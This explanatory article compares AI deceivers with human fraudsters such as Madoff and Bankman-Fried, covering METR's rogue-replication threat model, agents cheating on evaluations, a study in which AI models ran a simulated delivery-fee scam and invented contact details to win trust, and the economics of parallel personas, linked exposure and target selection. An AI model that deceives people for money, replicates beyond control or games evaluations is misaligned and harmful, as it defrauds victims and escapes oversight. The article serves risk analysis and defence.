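# How AI deceivers would differ from human fraudsters: speed, parallelism, motive and trust

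## Using a human fraud to judge what an AI could do

A human benchmark is a human case used to estimate what an AI system of a given ability could achieve. Discussions of whether AI systems might gain money or power by deception often use large financial frauds as benchmarks, such as Bernard Madoff's investment fund and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran until 2022. The reasoning is that if a gifted person could obtain billions of dollars by lying, an AI system with the same gifts might do so too, and could spend the money on computing power, hired help or political influence. These estimates concern an AI deceiver, meaning an AI system that itself plans and carries out a deception to gain money, access or power, rather than one that a human criminal uses as a tool.

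A human fraud is only a loose guide to what an AI could do. An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, works quickly and without sleep, and has no use for luxuries. It also has no old friends or decades-long career on Wall Street. Some of these differences make the human case an underestimate, others make it an overestimate, and several could have either effect.

### Madoff and FTX

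Madoff ran a respected brokerage in New York and an advisory business that promised clients steady returns from large-company shares hedged with options. In March 2009 he admitted in federal court that he had never made the trades. He had put clients' money in a bank account and paid withdrawals from it. This made the business a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls it profit. Madoff said the fraud began in the early 1990s, but prosecutors dated it to the 1980s. Clients, many of whom came through personal connections, held statements showing about $65 billion in November 2008, though the money they had paid in and not got back was closer to $17–20 billion. In December 2008, during the financial crisis, clients asked to withdraw more cash than the business had. Madoff confessed to his sons, and the FBI arrested him. In June 2009 a judge sentenced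 him to 150 years in prison, where he died in 2021.

FTX, founded in 2019, was a platform where customers traded $10–15 billion of cryptocurrency a day by 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and its largest customer, a trading firm called Alameda Research. He assured the public that FTX kept customers' money safe and did not invest it. Judge Barrington Parker's appeal opinion, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), recounts trial evidence that some deposits went into Alameda's bank account instead, and that special privileges in FTX's code gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit. Bankman-Fried used customers' money to cover Alameda's losses and to pay for investments, property and political donations. In 2022 cryptocurrency prices crashed and Alameda's lenders recalled loans. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX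 filed for bankruptcy nine days later. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* puts the losses at more than $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in 2023. He is serving 25 years and was ordered to forfeit about $11 billion. The appeal court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. He has since petitioned the Supreme Court, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), and the Court should decide later this year whether to hear the case. Unless he wins there or obtains a pardon, he becomes eligible for release in 2044, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*.

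Neither case gives a single obvious benchmark figure. The $65 billion on Madoff's statements never existed, and even the $17–20 billion overstates what he could have spent at any one moment, since a Ponzi scheme has to keep paying money out to look sound. With FTX, the dispute is over whether there was any lasting loss. Bankman-Fried maintains in his petition, as quoted by The Block, that there were always enough assets and that customers have now been repaid with interest. Parker held that this was no defence, because the fraud was complete once the money moved to Alameda, however sincerely Bankman-Fried meant to return it. That legal point is useful for a benchmark because a deceiver that wants resources needs control of other people's money for long enough to use it. Bankman-Fried had that control, whether or not customers later got all their money back.

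### The inference and its premises

Written out, the reasoning from a human fraud to an AI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The record: a person of ability A gained the sum S by deception.
2. The ability premise: the gain came from A and not from circumstances.
3. The circumstances premise: an AI system with ability A would face like circumstances.
4. Conclusion: the AI system could gain about S.

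Courts and bankruptcy trustees have established the record for Madoff and FTX about as well as anyone could wish, apart from the ambiguity over which sum to count. (An appeal court reads the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, so the opinion in Bankman-Fried's case is not a neutral history, but Parker notes that he did not meaningfully contest the bulk of it.)

The ability premise is much shakier. Bankman-Fried founded an exchange just before cryptocurrency boomed. Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion in late 2021 and by about $10 billion the following June, and hardly any of that drop reflected a change in his talent. Using Madoff and Bankman-Fried as benchmarks also introduces selection bias, because people choose them for the size of their frauds. Suppose 1,000 people of equal ability attempt a fraud, and one gains $10 billion while the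 other 999 gain $100,000 each. The average gain is about $10.1 million, so someone who looked only at the famous case would overestimate what a person of that ability can expect by a factor of almost a thousand.

The same arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion, because an AI system that could make a thousand attempts might reasonably hope for one enormous success. This holds only if the attempts are independent and the failed ones do not expose the others.

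"Ability" also covers several different skills, which in these frauds included persuasion, bookkeeping, judgement about when to reassure and when to keep quiet, and, in the case of FTX, some programming. An AI system may be much better than its human counterpart at one of these and much worse at another, which makes it unclear which human to compare it with.

Most of the differences between humans and AI systems affect the circumstances premise. The table shows which part of the inference each difference affects and whether it could raise or lower the estimate.

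| Difference | Premise it weakens | The benchmark is too low if | The benchmark is too high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelism: running many copies or conversations at the same time | Circumstances: a person has one working day | copies can work on separate victims without getting in each other's way | unmasking one false identity leads investigators to the others |
| Speed | Circumstances | the fraudster's own work was the bottleneck | victims, banks and auditors set the pace |
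| Tirelessness | Circumstances | human frauds fail through fatigue and lapses | they fail for outside reasons, such as a market crash |
| Motive | Ability: the sum depends on what a person wanted as well as on what they could do | people betray themselves by spending, or stop when they have enough | greed or ambition supplied a drive that the AI lacks |
| Relationships | Ability and circumstances: standing is neither a skill nor something an AI starts with | an AI can use the standing of people or firms that victims already trust | victims' trust rested on decades of personal acquaintance |

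Every row has an entry in both of the last two columns, so the fact that AI systems are faster or more numerous does not by itself show that they would steal more. We also need to know what limited the human fraud. Madoff and FTX both collapsed when withdrawals exceeded the available cash, and working faster or longer would not have given either fraudster more cash to pay out.

### From the revenue of a criminal trade to the earnings of AI agents

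A more careful version of the inference starts from a whole trade instead of one famous individual. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reasoned this way in a 2024 post, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In rogue replication, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) copy themselves onto computers beyond anyone's control and earn the money to pay for those computers. To judge whether such agents could support themselves, METR looked at the revenue of business email compromise, a fraud in which the criminal poses by email as an executive or a supplier and gets an employee to send a payment. If agents could do this work as well as the people who do it now, they might take over some of the revenue and spend it on computing power for more copies.

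Yearly earnings equal the size of the trade times the share that AI agents capture. For illustration, if the trade is worth $3 billion a year (close to the losses that American victims reported to the FBI for 2023), a 5 per cent share gives $150 million a year. A share of 1 per cent gives $30 million, and 10 per cent gives $300 million. Nobody has measured the share. Reported losses also only roughly indicate criminals' income, since banks recover some payments and launderers take a cut, while many victims never report their losses.

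This is still better than reasoning from Madoff. A trade's revenue comes from many offenders, most of them presumably of ordinary skill, so the estimate does not depend on one extraordinary person in extraordinary times. However, it depends more on the premise about circumstances. If email fraud rose sharply, banks and employers would tighten their checks, and human gangs would compete for the same victims. An estimate based on last year's revenue assumes that neither response would make much difference.

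In 2024, METR found no decisive barrier to such agents growing into a large population. It has since expressed less concern about particular models. It had earlier found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through rogue replication, and in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it judged the new model to be such a development. METR also estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

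The two positions are compatible, since in 2024 METR asked whether anything would stop sufficiently capable agents, and in the evaluation it asked whether one model and closely related models were capable enough. The reassurance covers only "incremental" advances on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it is no guide to much stronger models. METR also states in the evaluation report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it.

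METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Such an agent already runs on its developer's computers, so it might get more computing power without defrauding strangers. The revenue from email fraud is little help in estimating what an agent could gain by this route to resources.

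*AI Schemes Could 'Make Bernie Madoff's Fraud Look Trivial'* (Soltes and Kost, 2025) is at the other extreme from this cautious accounting, comparing what AI could do with Madoff's fraud by name. It is an August 2025 interview with Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who studies corporate misconduct. The interview opens with Charles Ponzi, whose charisma and false promises turned a simple plan to profit on coupons into one of history's best-known frauds. Ponzi schemes remain common, and cryptocurrency has created new opportunities for them.

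The claim in the title is stronger than the benchmark inference alone can support. The three premises imply a gain of about S, but a scheme that made Madoff's look trivial would need perhaps ten times S, or nearly $200 billion of clients' money. To reach that figure, some difference between AI systems and people must multiply the takings by a large factor. Parallelism is the natural candidate. Ponzi's charisma is less promising. An AI may be able to match charisma that works on a reader or listener, but that would only bring the estimate back to S.

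### Who is deceiving, and for whom

"AI schemes" is also an ambiguous phrase, because it can refer to three different actors.

In one kind of case, a human criminal uses AI as a tool. Fortune (2026) describes an employee in Hong Kong who wired $25 million to a gang after seeing a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation, of her company's finance chief. A case like this is good evidence of how convincing an AI-made imitation can be and how quickly a fraud can move. It isn't evidence of what an AI system would want, because people chose the victim and kept the money. The AI also can't be credited with the whole $25 million, since the gang had to receive the payment and presumably launder it, which an AI working alone would have to do itself.

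Another actor is an AI system that deceives to complete a task somebody gave it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", often in elaborate ways. Humans set the goal, and the agents came up with the cheating. Cheating on a test is very different from stealing money. But an agent that was told to raise funds and was just as willing to cheat would be an AI deceiver in the full sense, even though somebody else wanted the funds.

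The last actor is an AI system that pursues its own ends. Much of the material on this actor is speculative and does not always distinguish it from the others. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario that branches off from a better-known forecast of the same name, imagines about 100,000 self-copying AIs at large by November 2026, 70 per cent of them devoted to earning money by legal and illegal means. Most of these earners pay into anonymous accounts belonging to the people and companies that launched them, while the rest earn only to make more copies of themselves. Ånestrand calls all the AIs rogue because nobody controls them any longer, but most of the earners are still serving the ends of whoever launched them. Even those that earn only to replicate may be following instructions, since some people in the scenario release AIs with orders to do so. The percentages are a forecaster's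 guesses and should not be used as data about how AI systems behave.

Whether an AI is pursuing its own goal or one it was assigned may not much affect how much it could steal, because the same lies would bring in the same money. It greatly affects what happens to that money and whether there is a person the police can find.

### Many small thefts or one large fraud

The human cases also differ in kind. Business email compromise consists of many separate thefts, as does the pandemic relief loan fraud that Fortune gives as an example of what AI could enlarge. Each victim has to believe a false identity only briefly, usually that of someone they already trust. When one attempt fails, the criminal moves on to the next target. The total stolen is roughly the number of successes times the average amount taken, so it grows with the number of attempts.

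Madoff and FTX each built one large fraud on a reputation. Clients left their money with them for years, every satisfied client made the next one easier to win, and the sums grew as long as confidence lasted. When such a fraud fails, it fails completely. FTX went bankrupt nine days after a balance sheet was published, and all of its customers were affected at once.

FTX's customers lost $8 billion. To match that, a gang would need 320 thefts on the scale of the one in Hong Kong, or about 77,000 thefts of $104,000, the median loss in a large survey of workplace frauds. An AI system running in many copies might carry out 77,000 thefts, given enough victims and enough bank accounts to receive the money, and it would need no reputation of its own. But success at email fraud is very weak evidence of whether the same system could persuade a few thousand wealthy people to leave their savings with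 it for twenty years. METR's estimate is about the first kind of crime and the Madoff comparison is about the second, so a high figure for one does not confirm a high figure for the other.

### A survey of frauds that investigators solved

Two famous cases are a weak basis for generalising about fraudsters. The survey with the $104,000 median, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has published such surveys since 1996, and this is the fourteenth edition.

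It covers occupational fraud, which people commit against the organisation they work for. Between July and September 2025 the association asked certified examiners to describe the largest such case they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure they had identified the perpetrator. The United States and Canada accounted for 43 per cent of the cases.

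The losses in ACFE's survey are far smaller than those Madoff or Bankman-Fried caused. Half of the cases cost $104,000 or less, a quarter cost $600,000 or more, and the average was $1,457,000. The 2,402 cases total a little over $3.4 billion, less than half of what FTX's customers lost. Before calculating averages and totals, ACFE capped the top 2.5 per cent of losses at the value at the edge of that group and raised the bottom 2.5 per cent in the same way, so a giant fraud could hardly have shown up in those figures. But ACFE asked each examiner for their largest case, which pushes the typical loss up. Madoff and Bankman-Fried also controlled their firms and deceived the firms' clients, which is not the crime the survey covers. The survey is a better guide to what a dishonest employee, or an AI agent with an employee's access, can do than to the great frauds on investors.

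The main limit of ACFE's data is that they include only frauds that somebody caught and traced to a perpetrator. ACFE acknowledges that the data do not represent every occupational fraud, and nobody knows how large the missing part is. It estimates total losses at more than $5.5 trillion a year worldwide, but it calculates this by taking examiners' opinion that organisations lose 5 per cent of revenue to fraud and applying that rate to gross world product, which is not the same as revenue.

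Cases missing from the record can distort the picture of fraudsters as well as the count. Suppose that 1,000 people commit fraud, half of them careless and half careful, and that investigators catch 40 per cent of the careless and 10 per cent of the careful. The record will hold 200 careless fraudsters and 50 careful ones. Careless people will make up 80 per cent of known fraudsters but only half of all fraudsters, so anyone who assumes the record is representative will think fraudsters are more careless than they are.

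The same caution applies to any habit the survey finds common among offenders, such as spending beyond their means. The habit may be widespread among fraudsters, or it may be what got these ones caught. The survey could represent AI deceivers even less well. If an AI stole from a company under a false name and investigators never worked out who or what was behind it, the case would not qualify for the survey.

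## Running many false identities at once

Parallelism, or running many copies or conversations at once, might let an AI system carry out the 77,000 small thefts needed to match the losses of FTX's customers. It differs from speed, which means finishing one conversation or task sooner. A victim who answers messages once a day limits how fast a conversation can go, but the fraudster can still hold a thousand such conversations at once. A gang can do the same by taking on enough people, but it has to find, train, pay and supervise each of them, and some will be much better liars than others. Copies of an AI system are equally able and need computing power instead of wages.

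Most of these conversations need a persona, a false identity with a name, history and manner that the deceiver maintains with a target. How much parallelism helps an AI deceiver depends on how much it gains from each extra persona, and on what happens to the others when someone exposes one.

### Human gangs already work in parallel

The largest scam gangs run thousands of personas. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations between 2022 and 2025. In these scams, a fraudster befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

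The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing figures confirmed by the division's personnel staff. About 87 per cent of its roughly 300 people found targets and won their trust, working from playbooks under strict quotas. The other 13 per cent managed the business and extracted the money. Gressel and colleagues cite earlier research that such workers each handle dozens of conversations at once. If the 260 or so low-level workers handled 24 each, they would keep up more than 6,000 conversations at once.

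An AI deceiver would differ from a human gang mainly in cost and coordination. A scam compound needs dormitories, guards, trainers and interpreters. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a scam called "Date Bait", very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. Its staff used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to track the performance of departments with names like "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". Copies of one AI system could read the same records and would need no interpreter.

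Skill is scarce in human gangs too. In romance-baiting scams, workers who have won a target's trust must hand the target over to senior specialists, the only people the gangs allow to ask for money. An AI system would bring the same skill at this last step, good or bad, to every conversation, and for now insiders regard the step as too important to automate. Security experts similarly told The National in October 2026 that AI agents can manage many conversations and keep separate records for each target, but that a person may still have to step in when a target becomes suspicious.

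The gangs had not automated much by the time of the interviews. All 34 insiders asked about AI, from late 2024 into 2025, said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate messages, polish them or draft replies. Fewer than 35 per cent described automation pilots, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. None reported that AI ran a whole scam. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paid access to AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly reported that the criminals and propagandists the company had banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it.

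### What a conversation costs

More recent figures suggest that short conversations have become extremely cheap. Squire's *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether AI models would run a scam common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. The seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance (or $35 now and $35 on delivery), and never delivers. Ten models each played the seller in 30 conversations with each of four kinds of buyer, from credulous to guarded, for a total of 1,200 conversations. In each conversation, the same model played both seller and buyer. The seller's instructions were to get the buyer to send money, and never used the word "scam".

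The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61 per cent, usually by the third turn. Eight of the ten models played the seller almost every time. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Muse stopped to warn the buyer in 55. When the model played the seller, three of the four kinds of buyer paid between 87 and 92 per cent of the time. The guarded buyer, who wanted some sign of a real person who could be found again, paid only 21 per cent of the time. Some sellers met this demand by inventing one. Kimi, the most successful seller, gave the guarded buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations and received the money in all 16.

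These success rates are weak evidence of how often real people would pay. The buyers were instructed to want the furniture and were told they were in a simulation. Because one model played both sides, a high rate could reflect a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. Squire also set the models this task, so the results are not evidence that an AI would choose to steal. In 133 conversations, however, the seller identified the scam and took the money anyway, which shows that recognising a scam does not reliably stop a model from carrying it out.

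Generating both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. Trafficked labour is unlikely to be cheaper than that. But the marketplace conversations lasted a few turns, while a romance-baiting scam lasts for weeks. The agent that Gressel and colleagues built for a seven-day trust experiment reread summaries of past days and recent messages before each reply, and made further model calls to judge when to get back in touch. Sustaining a relationship this way costs far more than 1.5 cents, so the insiders may well have been right.

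Conversation is also only part of the expense. Squire left out the cost of marketplace accounts, listings and moving money. In the compounds, gangs often set up social media profiles with identity documents that cost $70 to $100. If a profile reaches 100 people before a platform closes it, the documents alone cost 70 cents to $1 per person, around 50 times the price of one of Squire's conversations.

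### Which targets are worth pursuing

Lowering the cost of conversations changes which people a fraudster can profitably pursue. Herley (2012) modelled this choice in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*. In the model, a share *d* of the population is viable, meaning they will lose money if the fraudster pursues them. Pursuing a viable target brings a net gain *G*, and pursuing anyone else loses *C*. The fraudster cannot tell who is viable but can rank people by how promising they look.

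Working down the ranking, the fraudster pursues a growing share of the viable targets (the true positive rate, *tp*) and also a growing share of everyone else (the false positive rate, *fp*). In a population of *N* people, the expected profit is

profit = [*d* × *tp* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *fp* × *C*] × *N*

Profit peaks where going a little further down the list adds exactly as much gain as cost. Setting the derivative with respect to *fp* to zero gives the slope of the curve of true against false positives at that point:

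slope = ((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (*C* / *G*)

The steeper the slope, the sooner a fraudster should stop working down the list from the most promising people. A fraudster who gains $2,000 from a success and loses $20 on a failure should continue as long as the next hundred or so people include at least one viable target. If a failure costs 20 cents, one in ten thousand is enough.

If *d* = 1 per cent and *G* = $2,000, the slope is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 when *C* is $20, and falls to 0.0099 when *C* falls to $0.20. To turn slopes into numbers of people, we need to know how good the ranking is. The table uses one of Herley's examples, in which a randomly chosen viable target ranks above a randomly chosen non-viable one 90 per cent of the time, with a population of one million. It also includes a scam to which only one person in 10,000 is vulnerable.

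| Viable targets | Cost of a wasted pursuit | Slope | People pursued | Victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $20 | 0.99 | 190,000 | 8,190 | $12.7 million |
| 1 in 100 | $0.20 | 0.0099 | 950,000 | 9,997 | $19.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 | 100 | 290 | 5 | $4,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.20 | 1.0 | 183,000 | 82 | $127,000 |

With one viable target in 100, a hundredfold fall in cost leads the fraudster to pursue five times as many people but find only 22 per cent more victims, because most viable targets already ranked high enough to pursue. (Even at $20, pursuing everyone would be slightly profitable, because the share of viable targets, *d*, is 1 per cent, and Herley's condition requires it to exceed *C* / (*G* + *C*), which is 0.99 per cent here.) With one viable target in 10,000, the number of victims rises about sixteenfold and the profit 28-fold. So cheap parallelism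 adds most to scams that work on very few people, and a human gang would hardly bother with those scams.

Herley found that variety among scams gives some protection. In one of his examples, if the same number of viable targets is split between 20 different scams, so that each scam has a twentieth of the density of viable targets, the fraudster reaches one-seventeenth as many of them. That protection weakens when each wasted pursuit takes almost no effort and an AI system can write 20 scams as easily as one.

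Low costs also help a fraudster survive bad luck. Herley considers a case in which one pursuit in 1,000 succeeds. After 1,000 attempts, the fraudster has a 37 per cent chance of having found no victim. At $20 an attempt, that means a loss of $20,000, enough to ruin a small operation, but at 20 cents an attempt the loss is $200. The failed conversations and the occasional success also provide data for improving the ranking. Herley thought a fraudster could hardly ever collect such data when victims are rare.

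Sending scam emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with each person who replies takes hours. Herley suggests that a far-fetched story about Nigerian riches helps scammers by putting off sceptical people, who would waste their time and then not pay. If this is right, AI deceivers would have less reason to tell implausible stories, since they would lose little by talking to sceptics. The explanation has not been well tested, though. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* notes that Herley had no data on which emails succeed, and offers the rival explanation that inexperienced scammers copy an easy and familiar format.

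### What the model leaves out

Herley assumes that the fraudster knows the density of viable targets, has no competitors and faces a population that does not change, and acknowledges that these assumptions are generous. They are even more generous when an AI system contacts 950,000 people out of a million, because people talk to each other and newspapers print warnings. If this cut the share of viable targets from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the profits of a fraudster who still pursued everyone at 20 cents each would fall from $19.8 million to $1.8 million. The same population would also be less likely to fall for later scams.

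Defenders can also automate conversations. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) discusses AI agents that pose as victims or accomplices to gather intelligence from scammers. In Herley's terms, such an agent is a false positive, but to the scammer it looks exactly like a real victim. If 100 real victims and 900 baiting agents answer a scam with equal enthusiasm, nine in ten of the scammer's most promising leads are worthless, and some of the agents will pass the scammer's bank details to investigators.

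Bank accounts may well be the tightest limit. Scammers commonly move stolen money through mule accounts, whose owners they recruit through job offers or romance scams, often without the owners understanding what is going on. If each account could take ten payments before a bank froze it, 77,000 thefts would need 7,700 accounts. An AI system can't create a new bank customer in a second, as it can a new conversation. It could use its conversations to recruit mules, but many more people might then notice something wrong.

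### When one exposure unmasks the rest

Suppose that an AI deceiver runs 100 personas and that each has a 1 per cent chance of exposure in any month. If the exposures are independent, the deceiver loses about one persona a month and continues with the other 99. But there may be linked exposure, where unmasking one persona leads investigators to others. In the extreme case, where any exposure unmasks all of them, the network survives a month only if no persona is exposed, which has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of lasting three months is about 5 per cent.

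If exposing one persona exposes all the others, adding personas eventually lowers the number expected to survive. When each persona has a 1% chance of being exposed in a month, the expected number still working after that month is *n* × 0.99^*n*, which is 37 for a network of 100, 27 for 200 and practically none for 1,000. The best size is roughly one divided by each persona's monthly chance of exposure, or about 100 here.

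A careful deceiver could divide the personas into ten groups of ten that share nothing with each other. Each group would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting the month, and about 90 personas would survive on average. However, separate groups need separate accounts, computers and ways of receiving money, which offsets some of the savings from running many personas at once.

Copies of one model may also share habits that make their false identities hard to keep separate. In Squire's simulated experiment, the sellers invented 33 phone numbers, all in the 555 range that American films use for fictional numbers, so a platform that searched for such numbers would have found every one. The sellers in all 1,200 conversations also had the same four payment handles, one for each payment app. In a real scam, a complaint from one victim could have closed an account that hundreds of other conversations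 relied on.

Wording can also link a human gang's false identities, since its workers copy and paste from shared scripts. AI makes this link easier to remove. Some of the gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied were already using models to write a different version of the opening "wrong number" message for each target. Websites and payment accounts are harder to vary, and Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* identifies them as the main links that fraudsters running fake shops try to hide.

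The risk that one exposed persona will reveal the others matters less when the money comes in quickly. If a typical victim pays on the third message, a network that lasts a month may already have paid for itself many times over. At the same monthly risk, a fraud that needs a good reputation for two years would have almost no chance of lasting that long with 100 fully linked personas. Running many personas at once therefore suits many small thefts much better than a long-running fraud like Madoff's.

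### Networks that companies have taken down

Companies have repeatedly found groups of personas through what the personas had in common. The scammers in a case OpenAI called "False Witness" posed as at least six law firms offering to recover money lost to earlier scams, and they reused some invented lawyers at several firms. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind the scam. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* describes a Russian-linked propaganda case in which six X accounts posted comments that matched a single batch written by one ChatGPT account.

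Timing can reveal a network even when the wording differs. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts on X, one posting about tariffs and the other falsely claiming that ChatGPT had leaked users' data. Accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them without prompting from OpenAI.

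Companies also pass leads to each other, so keeping personas on separate platforms gives a deceiver limited protection. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a Cambodian network whose personas included romantic partners, investment experts, gambling representatives and police. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the network's accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. It had done much the same in early 2025 with a romance-baiting network active on X, Facebook, Instagram and LINE, described in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025).

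Patterns across many accounts are valuable evidence because a single conversation can look innocent. Gressel and colleagues ran simulated romance-baiting conversations through three commercial safety filters, which flagged none of them because most of the messages were friendly and supportive. According to Realtid's *AI slår människor på bedrägeri*, a Swedish news report, Anthropic responded that the study used older models and that the company now detects about 97 per cent of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that the improvement mostly concerns the final stage, when the scammer asks for money.

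These cases may make networks look easier to catch than they are because, as with ACFE's survey, the record includes only those that somebody caught. People ran all of these networks, using AI as a tool, and an AI deceiver might separate its personas more carefully. If it ran on computers it controlled, it would also have no ChatGPT account for OpenAI to ban, although it would still need accounts with social media platforms and banks.

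A ban does not necessarily end an operation, either. OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. The user also described a wider effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which had evidently continued after many of the accounts were lost. When linked personas are exposed together, the deceiver loses the time spent building them and the trust they had gained, but is as able as before. An AI system that can produce new personas with little effort loses less than a human gang would, unless the old ones had built up a reputation.

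### Personas that vouch for one another

An AI deceiver starts with no reputation, so it might try to build one by having its personas recommend each other. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of AI agents that coordinate on their own, join real communities and create a false impression of consensus. Their paper is about politics, but the same method could make a fund or a shop look popular.

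Their article is a warning, not a report of something they observed. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines such a swarm more strictly, as several AI agents that keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to feedback and pursue a common goal with some independence. This definition excludes simple botnets, as well as sets of fake people that human operators still largely direct. By that standard, the components of a swarm already exist, but nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Every operation in the takedowns described above involved human direction, so these cases can only suggest how well mutual vouching would work.

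An agent with many false identities can use them to vouch for a seller, making one source look like many. Suppose a target thinks each independent recommendation doubles the odds that the seller is honest. Ten recommendations that seem independent then multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. If the target learns that one agent wrote all ten, they should at most double the odds, and they probably count against the seller.

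The operators of "Date Bait" used this method on dating platforms they controlled. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent men to Telegram, and the scammers then invited them to join the platforms, which had a feed of AI-written announcements congratulating invented clients on bonuses and prizes. OpenAI judged that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, though it could not verify the scammers' own figures. It is unclear how much the invented clients contributed. OpenAI thought targeted advertisements were a key reason men first engaged with the scam.

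In public, fake accounts that promote other fake accounts have attracted much less interest. The accounts on X that made false claims about ChatGPT repeatedly amplified the ones posting about tariffs, but most posts from both groups drew little or no visible response. OpenAI, which reported this, was a target of the campaign and so isn't a neutral observer, but it found the same in other cases. Posts from a single AI-written batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, and the difference seemed to depend more on the popularity of the account that posted them than on the text.

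The recommendations also create evidence. If each of 100 personas publicly endorses five others, there are 500 visible links, and an investigator who unmasks one persona has five more to examine. One of the Chinese operations that OpenAI studied wanted its accounts to interact so that its messages would spread, but it also wanted to keep their activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination, and it could not fully do both.

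The most successful invented person had help from real institutions. "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a political analyst with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, appeared as the author of 53 articles, some of them in established African newspapers. OpenAI linked many of the articles to a user probably based in Russia. Editors gave Godsin his standing by publishing him without checking, though a search of Norwegian research records was enough to cast doubt on it. The operation's own Facebook pages did far worse, with about 3,000 followers on one and almost none on three new ones.

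Invented colleagues and customers may therefore be enough to fool a target who decides quickly and looks only where the deceiver wants. They are a poor substitute for a reputation like Madoff's. His clients did not check his trades either, but many had come to him through people they knew, and a network of personas cannot include a friend the target has met in person.

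## Speed and tirelessness

A reputation like Madoff's takes years to build, so an AI deceiver might benefit from both speed and tirelessness. Speed is how much work it does per hour, and tirelessness means that its work doesn't get worse over long periods. Either can exist without the other, since a quick liar may be careless by evening and a slow bookkeeper may stay accurate all year.

### How much time speed saves

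Part of the time a fraud takes is the fraudster's own labour, *L*: writing messages, inventing documents and keeping false books. The rest, *V*, is the time that victims, banks and auditors take to reply, decide, pay or check. If an AI system does the labour *s* times as fast as a person, the whole fraud takes

*T* = *L*/*s* + *V*

Suppose a fraud needs 10 days of work and 80 days of waiting. A person finishes it in 90 days. An AI system that works 100 times as fast finishes in 0.1 + 80 = 80.1 days, a saving of 11 per cent. Working even faster could not bring the total below 80 days.

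A modest increase in speed is enough to save most of the time that can be saved. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. An agent working five times as fast as a person would finish the same fraud in 82 days, saving 8 of the possible 10 days.

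The balance changes with the kind of fraud. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Fraud | *L* | *V* | *T* for a person | *T* at 100 times the speed | How many times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chat scam that ends in an instant transfer | 1 day | 15 minutes | 1 day | about 30 minutes | 50 |
| The example above | 10 days | 80 days | 90 days | 80.1 days | 1.12 |
| A fund that needs a five-year record | 100 days | 1,825 days | 1,925 days | 1,826 days | 1.05 |

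*V* is small where victims decide and pay quickly. Instant bank transfers arrive in seconds and cryptocurrency usually within minutes or an hour, and victims can rarely reverse either. *V* is large where victims want a track record, because a fund needs five years to produce five years of results. The deceiver could forge the history, but the forgery would have to fool anyone who checks it.

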